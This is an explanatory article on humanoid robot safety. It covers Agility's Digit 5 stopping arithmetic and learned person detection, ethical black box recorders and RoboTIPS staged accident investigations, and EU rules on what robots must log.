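Performance level d has long been the usual requirement in industrial robot standards, and Automation World reports that the safety PLC in the earlier Digit met it.

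Nobody establishes such a rate by waiting for failures. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. By the rule for clean runs, even 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure would rule out only rates above about one in 22,000 hours, which is enough for level a. Demonstrating level d would take three million hours without a dangerous failure.

Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the parts. Suppose one electronic channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. If two independent channels can each stop the robot, and a daily self-test detects a failed channel, both would be down together about once in 400 million hours. But if 2 per cent of faults have a shared cause, such as overheating, that disables both channels, the rate rises to once in five million hours. That is still level d, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

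This arithmetic works well for relays and processors, but much less well for detecting people, the first step in the chain. Digit 5's human detection runs on IGX Thor, a computer platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and a neural network can miss a crouching person even when every component works. Suppose 20 people an hour approach the robot and the network misses one in 10,000. It would then miss someone every 500 hours. If each miss counted as a dangerous failure, that would be 2,000 times as often as level d allows. Most misses would injure nobody, since the robot would also have to be moving towards the person, but a level d controller cannot respond to someone the detector has missed.

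An older solution is a laser scanner that stops the machine for any object within a set distance. It is much easier to certify, but it can't tell people from other objects. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the robot must recognise a human as a human and "not a stone pillar". A robot that can do this can keep working beside pillars, but its safety system must again include a learned model.

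Agility acknowledges the difficulty and is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI in safety functions. It wants makers to measure how often their models fail, find out why, and keep checking after delivery for conditions nobody anticipated. These demands are sensible, but Agility's account gives no such measurements for Digit 5.

### How much room a stop needs

Suppose Digit 5 is walking at 1 metre per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that machine safety standards commonly assume. Detection and decision take 0.3 seconds and braking takes 0.5. These times are assumptions, since Agility's account does not give any. The braking time corresponds to feet that push on average 20 centimetres ahead of a centre of mass one metre up. The robot has to start reacting at a distance of at least

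S = vₚ × (tᵣ + t_b) + vᵣ × tᵣ + vᵣ × t_b / 2 + m,

where vₚ and vᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, tᵣ is the reaction time, t_b is the braking time, and m is a margin for outstretched arms and measurement errors. With a margin of half a metre, this gives 1.28 + 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.5, or about 2.3 metres.

By then the robot has stopped but could still fall. If kneeling takes another 1.5 seconds and the person keeps walking, the distance grows by 2.4 metres to about 4.7. Halving the robot's speed cuts the distance for a standing stop to 1.6 metres, but stopping and kneeling still takes 4.0 metres, because the person walks most of that distance. Most people would stop for a kneeling robot, but someone looking at a phone might not.

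A person who steps out from behind a shelf two metres away is too close for the robot to stop in time from full speed, even with a perfect detector. eWeek's *Nvidia's New 'Halos' System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* describes one remedy, in which warehouse cameras cover blind corners and the robot adjusts its speed before anyone appears. According to Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026), Agility has also hired the safety company FORT Robotics to add sensing from outside the robot and a pendant that lets a person stop it. FORT Robotics' *FORT Wireless E-Stop Pro* describes a wearable stop button the company already sells, whose commands have SIL 3 certification. The certification does not cover the wearer's reactions. If pressing the button takes a second longer than automatic detection, the standing stop needs another 2.6 metres.

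### A standard still in preparation

ISO 25785-1 is meant to set requirements for makers of industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. Existing standards leave a gap because they mostly separate industrial robots from service robots, and many of their stopping rules suit machines that stay in place when the power goes off. The new standard will have to establish which postures count as safe, how reliable the balance control must be while the robot moves into them, and how much room to leave for a fall.

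In mid-2026 the working group was still writing the standard. In October, Koetsier (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that standards for humanoids without fences were nowhere near ready. Agility proposed the standard and is helping to write it. Such involvement is normal, and few others have its experience, but Agility will have to meet the requirements it helps to set. The standard will be voluntary, and it will apply only to industry, not to amusement park shows or robots in kitchens.

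Digit 5 therefore has no finished standard of its own to meet. Agility is aiming for the CE mark, which it needs to sell the robot in the European Union, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a trade report. The company has also joined an NVIDIA inspection programme. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* describes this as preparation for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland, so joining does not certify the robot.

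Outsiders have confirmed very little. The press reports repeat Agility's description and its video, and 凤凰网 concludes that only real deployments can show how well the safety features work in different factories and over long use. Early access is due in the first half of 2027 and general sale at the end of that year. *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, November 2026) still described the robot as in development. Johnson's statement to McKinsey that cooperative safety was a hard problem but "we have solved it" seems premature.

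Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, is much more sceptical. He became reluctant to go near walking robots after an earlier Digit fell close to him, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*. The ten feet in the title, about 3 metres, is a reasonable distance by the calculation above. Brooks also thinks that today's two-legged robots cannot meet the certification requirements for shared work areas in many countries. Digit 5 is an attempt to prove this wrong, and certification by an independent body would be good evidence that the attempt had succeeded.

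### The price of stopping

Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If Diez meant feet, each enclosure takes up 18.6 square metres. A circle with a radius of 2.3 metres, the distance for a standing stop, covers about 17 square metres, and one with a radius of 4.7 metres covers about 70. People can walk through these circles, which is an advantage over plexiglass, but the robot loses time when they interrupt it. If 20 people an hour come close enough to make it kneel, and each interruption lasts 20 seconds, the robot loses 11 per cent of its working time.

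In a busy aisle the loss would be much greater, and a site manager might be tempted to shorten the distances. Graded responses help because the robot can slow down for someone far away and kneel only for someone close. But engineers have to check each extra response, and people nearby have to learn to expect it.

### Harm at a safe distance

The separate safety system is a good defence against the robot walking into people or falling on them. Customers will not need to understand the policy to trust the robot on this point if Agility can show that the detection and controlled descent are reliable enough, and that nobody can switch off the safety controller through the main computer.

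But a robot can hurt someone without coming near them. Agility hopes to move from factories into hospitals, at first in areas where only trained staff work. Suppose a robot there puts the wrong medicine on a tray, and a nurse collects it after the robot has left. The safety controller would not intervene, because distance, speed and force all stayed within their limits.

Stopping can itself do harm, depending on the task. A robot can safely drop to its knees while holding an empty plastic bin, but if it is holding an open pot of soup, it may scald the person it stopped to avoid. A controller that measures only distance and speed would give the same command in both cases. It would need information about the load to respond differently, and a controller becomes harder to check as it takes more factors into account.

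Some of these dangers also have simple, separate remedies. A barcode scanner can check a medicine against the prescription regardless of how the policy chose it, and a locked lid keeps soup in the pot when the robot kneels. But engineers have to anticipate each danger, which is feasible for a hospital storeroom with a fixed list of jobs and much harder for a kitchen robot that takes any request.

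## A flight recorder for robots and a staged accident with a Pepper humanoid

When a robot hurts someone in a way its engineers did not foresee, investigators have to work out what it did. After the kick in Urumqi, there was no public log to help them. Nine years earlier, Alan Winfield, who helped build the NAO's Ethical Layer, and Marina Jirotka of Oxford University had argued in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and the relevant internal states.

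They argue that without a record, investigators cannot find out how and why a robot caused an accident, so nobody can establish who was responsible, and the public will not trust robots. Winfield told The Guardian that if an investigator finds no internal log, it will be "more or less impossible to tell what happened", according to Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”*. This slightly overstates the problem for an accident that bystanders filmed. The Urumqi video shows where the boy was standing, but it cannot show which command the robot had received or whether any sensor had detected him.

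The claim about trust has less support. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues cite a survey on driverless cars in which 73 per cent of respondents expected a ban on driving software that cannot recall the details of a collision. People evidently want such records, but that does not mean they would trust a robot because it had a recorder.

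### What the draft standard would store

Five years later, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a first draft of an open standard for these recorders in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Social robots are designed to interact directly with people. The recorder can be software in the robot's controller, a separate program on a network or part of a physical box.

Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder should never change what the robot does. The controller sends sensor readings, motor commands, actual motor positions and the robot's decisions. The draft also suggests that a robot could use its records to answer "Why did you just do that?", but acknowledges in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule, because the controller would have to read the recorder.

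The recorder holds three types of record:

- A single metadata record describes the robot. It includes the robot's name and manufacturer, the contact details of a responsible person and the version of the recorder.
- A single "data data" record describes the contents of the recorder, such as the number of records and the times of the oldest and newest.
- Many robot data records, each with a date and time, describe what the robot sensed and did. When the storage is full, new ones overwrite the oldest.

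Robot data can include the commanded and actual position of every motor, the battery level, readings from touch sensors and gyroscopes, sound clips, camera images, and commands to the robot and its replies. A decision field holds a four-digit code and, if the maker wishes, a reason in words. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and records the reason "obstacle detected".

Nearly all of this is optional. A robot data record must contain only the time, its own length and a checksum (a short number that reveals accidental damage to the record), so a recorder that stored just these three items every two seconds would seem to comply. Some freedom makes sense because a robot without a camera cannot store images, but the draft could have required each robot to record data from whatever sensors it has. Even the robot's version number is optional, although an investigator would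 want it almost immediately.

In the blog post *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) called the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. It does not specify hardware that would survive a fire or a fall, or who may read the records. Each manufacturer decides what its decision codes mean, so an investigator needs the manufacturer's list to read them. The draft also calls for a 64-bit checksum but gives it eight hexadecimal characters, which hold only 32 bits. Anyone who alters a record can calculate a matching checksum, so the log needs other protection against deliberate changes.

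The suggested timing suits slow robots. By default, the recorder would store motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds, and commands and replies as they occur. If the kick in Urumqi took 0.7 seconds, a recorder with these settings would have had about a one in three chance of recording one set of motor positions during it. A humanoid needs far more frequent records, which the format allows.

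### Reading an invented log

Suppose a humanoid with such a recorder hands a cup to a woman in a kitchen, and she later reports a bruised wrist. The recorder uses the default timing. The table gives the relevant entries in plain words.

| Time | What the recorder stored |
|---|---|
| 15:02:08.4 | Command: "bring me the cup" |
| 15:02:20.0 | Image: cup in the robot's hand, woman sitting at the table |
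| 15:02:23.1 | Decision 0012, reason: "person ready" |
| 15:02:24.0 | Elbow commanded to 40°, actually at 39°; touch sensor on the hand reads 0 |
| 15:02:26.0 | Elbow commanded to 75°, actually at 52°; touch sensor reads 640 |
| 15:02:28.0 | Elbow commanded to 75°, actually at 75°; touch sensor reads 0 |
| 15:02:30.0 | Image: cup on the floor, woman holding her wrist |

At 15:02:26 the elbow was 23 degrees short of its commanded position while the hand was touching something. A stiff motor could explain the gap but not the touch reading, so something probably blocked the arm. Two seconds later the arm had reached its target, which suggests that it kept pushing until the obstacle gave way. The log shows no decision to stop. Either no evaluator flagged the movement, or the maker had not defined a code for such a flag.

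The log does not show whether the woman was reaching for the cup or had her arm on the table all along, because neither image shows the moment of contact. "Person ready" is the software's conclusion, which may have been wrong. The force of the push is also unknown, since the touch reading is on a scale from 0 to 999 that the draft does not convert to newtons. An investigator would have to ask the woman what she was doing and the maker how the robot decides that a person is ready.

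### The accident in the assisted living studio

RoboTIPS, a research project that Winfield and Jirotka worked on, tested recorders by staging accidents and asking outsiders to investigate them. The first staged accident used Pepper, a wheeled humanoid about 1.2 metres tall with a tablet on its chest. SoftBank Robotics made about 27,000 Peppers between 2014 and 2021, according to *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns* (2024).

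In the scenario, an elderly person lives alone with a robot that fetches drinks, gives reminders about medicine and should call for help if the person stops moving. A neighbour finds the person on the kitchen floor, next to an overturned chair. The robot is wandering aimlessly and has not raised the alarm. An early plan in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) included leg bruises consistent with a collision with the robot, so that investigators would have to consider whether it had caused the fall.

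The team rehearsed the accident in April 2022 in a studio flat at Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Five colleagues played the resident, the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex. Only the resident knew the whole story in advance. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the scene and the robot, interviewed everyone and studied the recorder's data. According to Winfield, they correctly worked out the robot's role from the data and from witnesses who were "not always reliable".

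The full exercise followed on 15 July 2022, with five volunteers and a Pepper that ran a predefined behaviour. One of the two investigators was an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. According to RoboTIPS (2025), they too correctly deduced the robot's role.

The published accounts still don't make clear what that part was. Winfield kept the April findings secret to avoid spoiling the July exercise, and the July announcement includes neither the contents of the log nor the witnesses' statements. It promises a full report in a journal, but the project's list of *publications and useful links*, which runs to 2025, includes no paper devoted to the exercise. Outsiders therefore cannot check which conclusions came from the log, which from the witnesses, or what the investigators failed to explain.

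*Robot Accident Investigation*, by Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, includes a fictional investigation of a very similar accident, written before the staged exercises. It shows how the two kinds of evidence could fit together. The resident, Rose, remembers climbing on a chair and slipping, but nothing afterwards. The recorder's 24 hours of data show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in the flat, including at the time of the fall. Its camera and navigation sensors were also producing errors. The robot had asked for help aloud several times, but only about the connection, and Rose had probably not understood.

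The cleaner says she had been wiping the whole robot with disinfectant every week, as the housing complex required, which the log could not show. This had almost certainly damaged the sensors. The investigators then arrange the facts in a graph of causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have helped, because its signal also went through the hub.

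The invented accident illustrates the method well, but the same people invented the accident and the evidence, so the two fit together. The staged exercises are better tests because the investigators did not know the answer. However, both teams had the log, so the exercises cannot rule out that investigators could have reached the same conclusion without it, from the witnesses and the robot alone.

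### A scuffle and a power cut

RoboTIPS published much more about a later exercise. In February 2024, volunteers at the same laboratory acted out two warehouse accidents, which *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes. A worker called Paul wore a powered exoskeleton, a 6.2-kilogram frame on the arms that helps with lifting. Its recorder stored 12 values once a second. Six came from muscle-activity sensors and the commands based on them, and six gave the position, torque and temperature of the two elbows.

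In the first accident, Paul and a colleague, Mike, got into a scuffle and Mike fell. Mike said Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denied. The log showed no arm movement at that moment, which supported Paul. But the muscle data were missing because of an unplanned fault, and the investigators had low confidence in their conclusion. The recorder also measured movement only at the elbows, so a stiff-armed shove driven by the legs and shoulders might have left little trace.

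Later, Paul was lifting boxes alone, against advice, when one fell on his face. He said that the exoskeleton had stopped responding, while the manager thought that Paul was upset and had made a wrong movement. All the values in the log had dropped to zero at the time of the accident, which supported Paul's account, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. This was correct, as the organisers had disconnected it on purpose.

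Winfield and colleagues call this evidence clear and unambiguous, but their own debriefing suggests that a row of zeros could also mean the recorder had failed. The investigators therefore recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is powered up and working. They also found the data hard to read and wanted a way to plot or replay them. In hindsight, they would have studied the log before the interviews to ask better questions, although they warned that a log can be both persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

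In a 2023 exercise about a girl's toy robot dog, RoboTIPS had staged the investigation but not the accident. In the scenario, a software virus had changed the robot's behaviour, and the investigators identified the cause from the recorder and the witnesses' accounts. The test would have been harder if the virus could also have altered the recorder's data.

### When there is no decision to record

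The Pepper in the July exercise followed a behaviour programmed in advance. Such a program has a limited number of steps, so each can have a code and a reason. If the log contains "turn left, obstacle on the right", an engineer can find the corresponding line of the program.

A VLA has no such line, and nothing between its inputs and its movements corresponds to "person ready". A recorder that stores its inputs and movements shows what happened but not why. The maker could have a language model fill in the reason field, but Salvini and colleagues point out that an explanation produced after the event may not match the process that led to the action. They also worry that judges who know little about AI might believe the explanation because it comes from a machine.

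A better approach is to keep enough data to run the policy again. For a VLA, that takes more than the sensor and controller data on Calvert's list. The log would have to contain at least:

- the images, joint readings and instruction exactly as the model received them, with the time of each;
- a hash that identifies the model's weights, and the versions of the other software and of the processor;
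- the random seed for each sequence of movements, a number from which the software generates all the random numbers it uses;
- the version, score and threshold of every evaluator, and whether it stopped or changed the movement;
- settings such as force limits, and every change to them during the run.

The evaluator's threshold is easy to forget, but an investigator can't interpret the score without it. Suppose a failure detector gave a score of 0.68 just before a cup fell. If the threshold was 0.7, the detector worked as designed and somebody had set the threshold too high. If it was 0.5, there should have been an alarm, and the investigator has to find out what happened to it.

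The weights cannot be recreated from a hash, so the maker must also keep a copy of every version it releases. An engineer can then use the hash to find the right version, run it with the stored inputs and seed, and compare its output with the logged movement. The two may differ slightly because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, but a large difference means something in the log is missing or wrong.

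Once the replay matches, the engineer can change one thing at a time. If a robot hit a child's hand, the engineer could paint the hand out of the image and run the model again. If the movement stays the same, the hand probably did not affect the policy's output. This test is much better evidence than any explanation the robot might generate about itself, although it still doesn't give a reason for the movement in the ordinary sense. The test also works only for the recorded sequence of movements. If the arm had moved differently, the next images would have been different too, and the engineer would need a simulator to produce them.

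### A day of camera images

Images take up most of the storage. In the draft standard's example, one camera stores a 307,200-byte image every ten seconds, or 8,640 images a day. A humanoid with two cameras and a VLA that plans a new movement twice a second needs more. The table compares several choices for a robot that runs for 24 hours, with no compression beyond that in the draft's example.

| What the recorder keeps | Images per second | Bytes per image | Storage per day |
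|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, as in the draft's example | 0.1 | 307,200 | 2.7 GB |
| Two cameras, only the reduced images the VLA used | 4 | 150,528 | 52 GB |
| Two cameras, full images whenever the VLA plans | 4 | 921,600 | 319 GB |
| Two cameras, full video | 60 | 921,600 | 4.8 TB |

The full images here are 640 by 480 pixels, with three bytes of colour per pixel. Many VLAs shrink their images to 224 by 224 pixels before using them, and a recorder that keeps these small versions has the images it needs to replay the policy. They would take up 52 gigabytes a day, so a one-terabyte drive would hold about 19 days of them. But the investigator would get a blurry view of the room and could not rerun an evaluator that used the full images.

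The other data take up less space. Three four-byte numbers for each of 40 joints, stored 500 times a second, come to about 21 gigabytes a day, and the seeds add less than two megabytes. Storage is therefore a serious obstacle only if the recorder keeps full video for days. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds, according to Winfield and colleagues. A humanoid could keep detailed data for an hour and a sparser record for a week, and stop overwriting both as soon as it detects a fall or a hard contact.

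### A recorder in the bedroom

A recorder that could explain Rose's accident would also have stored her day, including her conversations and perhaps her visits to the bathroom. A robot collects more than a fixed security camera because it moves from room to room. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, warn that robots can monitor people's behaviour and infer their preferences without consent, and that companies or governments could use the data to track someone around the clock. Even a flawless robot would create this risk every day, and most households would never need the recording for an investigation.

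The recorder creates a privacy risk even though it adds no new sensors. The robot already needs cameras and microphones to do its job, but the recorder stores images that might otherwise disappear after half a second, and these could embarrass someone later.

Overwriting old data is a better answer. If the recorder keeps only an hour of images, stores them only inside the robot and releases them only after an injury, there is little for anyone to steal or misuse. But some accidents then become harder to explain. In the fictional case, the connection had been failing for 24 hours, and an hour of data might have made the problem look like a single glitch. Records of connection failures and motor positions reveal far less about people than images do, so the recorder could keep them for longer.

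It must also be clear who owns the data. Bose, of Washington University School of Law, argues that the owner of a self-driving car should be the sole owner of its recorder's data, and that nobody should share the data for commercial purposes without the owner's consent. This rule works less well for a robot in a home, where the owner may be a care company with an incentive to hide an accident, and the images may show a resident, a nurse and visiting grandchildren. An injured person should probably have a right to the relevant part of the recording, whoever owns the robot.

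Aviation instead limits how the data may be used. Information collected in a major accident investigation may serve only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims, so that staff can speak openly. A similar rule would ease some fears about a recorder at home, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2017 proposal, which presents the ethical black box as essential for establishing accountability and responsibility. An injured person would lose their best evidence if investigators could not use the data to assign blame, but if they could, the police and divorce lawyers would ask for it too. Salvini and colleagues note that Apple and Amazon have both refused to give investigators data from customers' devices. A robot's maker might likewise cite privacy to withhold a log when doing so serves its own interests.

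The objection is strong against a robot that uploads everything to its maker, but much weaker against one with a sealed recorder that keeps data only briefly. A family could reasonably accept a robot with such a recorder even if they refused one that uploads everything.

### Who would fit one

The Next Web (2022) reported that the RoboTIPS researchers hoped the ethical black box would become standard. It is unclear whether any humanoid now on sale has one. Makers keep logs for maintenance, but a log that only the maker can read, and that the maker can delete, would not help an independent investigator.

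IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems, already partly covers this topic. Winfield was among its main contributors. It defines testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, separately for groups such as users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For investigators, the higher levels involve recording what the system did. A robot may rate well for users because it comes with a clear manual, but badly for investigators because it keeps no usable record. The standard is voluntary and does not specify which level a particular humanoid needs.

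Someone other than the maker has to insist on a recorder. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* reports that Winfield wanted the law to require one. Stanford HAI's *should self driving cars and care bots all come black box recorders* describes a separate proposal, published in Nature Machine Intelligence, that relies on insurers, courts and customers instead. One of its authors was an executive at the reinsurance company Swiss Re. Insurers have a good reason to ask for recorders, since they pay for accidents that nobody can explain. A hospital that buys fifty humanoids can make a recorder a condition of the contract, but a family that buys one has to take what the maker offers unless the law requires more.

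## What European law requires to be recorded

From 20 January 2027, makers that sell new machines in the European Union must build them to keep certain records of their own software. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets this requirement. It defines machinery roughly as a powered assembly of linked parts that move for a specific application, which covers a humanoid. The required records contain much less information than those of an ethical black box, and their main purpose is to let authorities check that a machine is legal.

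CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone the rules on software records to 11 December 2027, arguing that the rules were unclear and the technical standards would arrive too late. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed the delay. The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 but kept the January date.

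The law that applies to each individual robot depends on the date it enters the EU market. A humanoid that enters on 19 January 2027 falls under the 2006 directive, which requires none of these records, and its owner may use it for years.

The Regulation may not cover some humanoids. It excludes equipment made specifically for amusement parks, although a general-purpose robot like the one in Urumqi would probably still be covered if a park hired it. It also excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, and the maker of a humanoid for housework could argue that the robot is such an appliance.

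### Versions for five years, decisions for one

The Regulation's requirements on protection against corruption (meaning damage to software or data, not bribery) and on control systems include three kinds of record:

| What the machine must record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of changes to the software or its configuration | All | No period given |
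| A log of interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market or into service | All | Five years from the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function | Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy | One year from collection |

A machine must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.

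The version log records which evaluator was in use, and the decision data record its results. Suppose a worker is hurt by a humanoid on 17 May, and the log shows that version 4.2 of its person detector replaced version 4.1 on 3 May. An engineer can test version 4.2 with a crouching dummy and may find that it often misses people in that position, but the test cannot show whether it missed the worker. The decision data might show this, for example with the entry "no person within 2.3 metres, no stop", but the engineer would still need the version log to know which detector to test.

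The different retention periods make some sense, since a robot may receive a few updates a year but make several safety decisions a second. But one year is short when someone has been injured, because the EU's 2024 product liability directive generally gives them three years to start a claim, and the maker may lawfully have deleted the records of the robot's decisions by then.

Five years can also be too short, because the period runs from a version's upload, not its replacement. If a robot has run version 4.2 for six years when it injures someone, and the maker replaces that version the next day, the log entry for 4.2 may already have expired. The robot would then identify only the new version.

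The log also covers only safety software. In a humanoid with a separate safety controller, like Agility's Digit 5, the maker could argue that the policy is not safety software, because people's safety does not depend on it. A new policy would still leave evidence of a software change, but the Regulation does not specify how long that evidence must be kept. Separating safety from the policy more fully therefore weakens the maker's duty to track the policy's versions.

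### When an outside body must assess a detector

Makers can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must assess six categories, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Two of these involve machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The other is machines with such a system built in, though the outside body assesses only that system, not the whole robot.

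The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but most makers train a network in advance and freeze its weights before delivery, so that it changes only with an update. On a narrow reading, a frozen detector does not evolve by itself and needs no compulsory outside assessment on this ground. A wider reading would require the assessment, because the detector's behaviour came from training rather than from rules that somebody wrote.

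The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the wide one makes more sense for safety. Freezing a network makes it easier to test, because the tested version is the one in use, but doesn't make it easier to see why the network misses a crouching person. The choice of reading also affects what must be recorded, because the duty to keep decision data uses the same term. A maker that successfully argued that nothing in its robot evolves would have to log the detector's versions but not its decisions.

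Official guidance has not settled this. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed a chapter on protection against corruption on 5 November 2026, but the text on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from its editors. The guide will not be legally binding. The ETUC reports that industry associations also asked to postpone the outside assessments until at least 24 months after the guide covers the topic. Their case is stronger here than on the version log, because it is hard to prepare for an assessment without knowing whether it applies, while any maker that sends out updates can record the date and version.

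Under the Regulation, neither the robot nor its operators may modify settings or rules where this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An operator tired of false alarms should therefore be unable to raise a detector's threshold beyond a safe limit.

### How the AI Act reaches a humanoid

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (usually the maker) and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

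Until the summer of 2026, these duties were due to apply directly to some humanoids. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, concludes that a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

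A humanoid that counts as machinery will have to meet the new requirements if it enters the market once they apply and two conditions hold:

1. Its AI is a safety component, or the AI system is itself the product. Under the amended definition, a safety component includes AI whose failure would endanger people's health, even if its main purpose is to automate a task. A VLA that swings a heavy crate could therefore qualify.
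2. The product must undergo assessment by an outside body.

The second condition again depends on the word "self-evolving". A humanoid with a learned person detector may need an outside assessment, and its maker would then have to meet the new AI requirements. A humanoid that runs the same VLA but relies on a conventional laser scanner may not need the assessment, in which case these rules would not require a log, even though the VLA could be just as unpredictable.

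The Commission's instructions cover Article 12 on automatic recording, Article 19 on the provider's logs and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents, but not Article 26 on the deployer's logs. A warehouse that stores its robots' logs on its own server may therefore have no duty under these rules to keep them.

The AI Act can still apply directly because of how a humanoid is used. If a humanoid also scores how well warehouse staff work, that function is high-risk under the Act's list of sensitive uses, and the full record-keeping rules apply from 2 December 2027. Humanoids that legally count as toys or medical devices can also come under the Act directly from 2 August 2028 if they need an outside safety assessment.

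### Reporting attacks and supplying updates

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use involves a direct or indirect data connection, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Nearly every modern humanoid has such a connection. The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and they also apply to products already on the market.

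A maker must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within one month for a severe incident.

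The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Makers must then deal with vulnerabilities and provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. This rule exists to keep products secure, but it may also help an investigator obtain an old version of a robot's software.

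The Act also requires products to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data and changes to functions, but the user must be able to opt out. The opt-out protects a family's privacy, but a warehouse manager could also use it to switch off a record that might later show who changed a robot's settings.

### A worker hurt two weeks after an update

Suppose a humanoid enters the EU market on 1 March 2027 and is put to work in a warehouse. On 3 May its maker installs a new policy and a new person detector. On 17 May the robot turns round while carrying a crate and breaks a worker's arm. Suppose also that the robot and its detector count as self-evolving, the case in which investigators have the most records.

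| Record | Who holds it | Keep until | Who may demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the software change on 3 May | Not specified | Not specified | National authority |
| Version of the new detector | Not specified | 3 May 2032 | National authority |
| The detector's decisions on 17 May | Not specified | 17 May 2028 | National authority |
| Technical documentation | Maker | At least 1 March 2037 | National authority |
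| AI Act logs for the robot as machinery | Nobody has to keep them | – | – |

The Regulation requires the control system to make logging possible, but it does not specify whether the logs stay in the robot, on the warehouse's server or with the maker. If they stay in the robot, the employer has them, but somebody must secure them before the robot goes for repair. If the maker has them, the employer may be unable to read them.

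Under the Machinery Regulation, an authority must give reasons when it requests the version log or the decision data. Both records serve "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets the safety requirements, and the regulation gives an injured worker no right to them. However, the 2024 product liability directive lets a court order a maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. It is unclear whether the word "exclusively" would give the maker grounds to resist such an order. That would be perverse, since the worker has a stronger interest in the decision data than anyone else.

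An authority can also demand source code that is part of the technical documentation if it needs the code to check the robot's safety. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand. This definition covers the program that compares distances with limits, but probably not the billions of weights in a VLA.

The maker has to report under the Cyber Resilience Act only if security was involved, so it has nothing to report if the new detector was simply worse than the old one. If the maker learns at 9 a.m. on 20 May that an attacker exploited a flaw in the update system, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on 21 May and the full notification by 9 a.m. on 23 May. These reports go to cybersecurity authorities, and the people investigating the broken arm are not guaranteed to see them.

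The records might show that the new detector was running and did not register a person, which would be a big improvement on Urumqi, where no log became public. If instead they show that the detector registered the worker and triggered a stop, the investigators need to know what the rest of the robot did next, and the law does not clearly require any record of that. The camera images, the instruction, the policy's random seed and the commands to the motors could be missing. The decision data may also lack detail, because the Regulation does not specify how detailed they must be. A single line reading "no stop", without the detector's score or threshold, might be enough.

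The Regulation also does not require anyone to preserve additional data after an accident. A manufacturer could overwrite the camera images the same day and still have every record listed in the table. A buyer that wants to replay the policy will have to specify the missing items in its contract.

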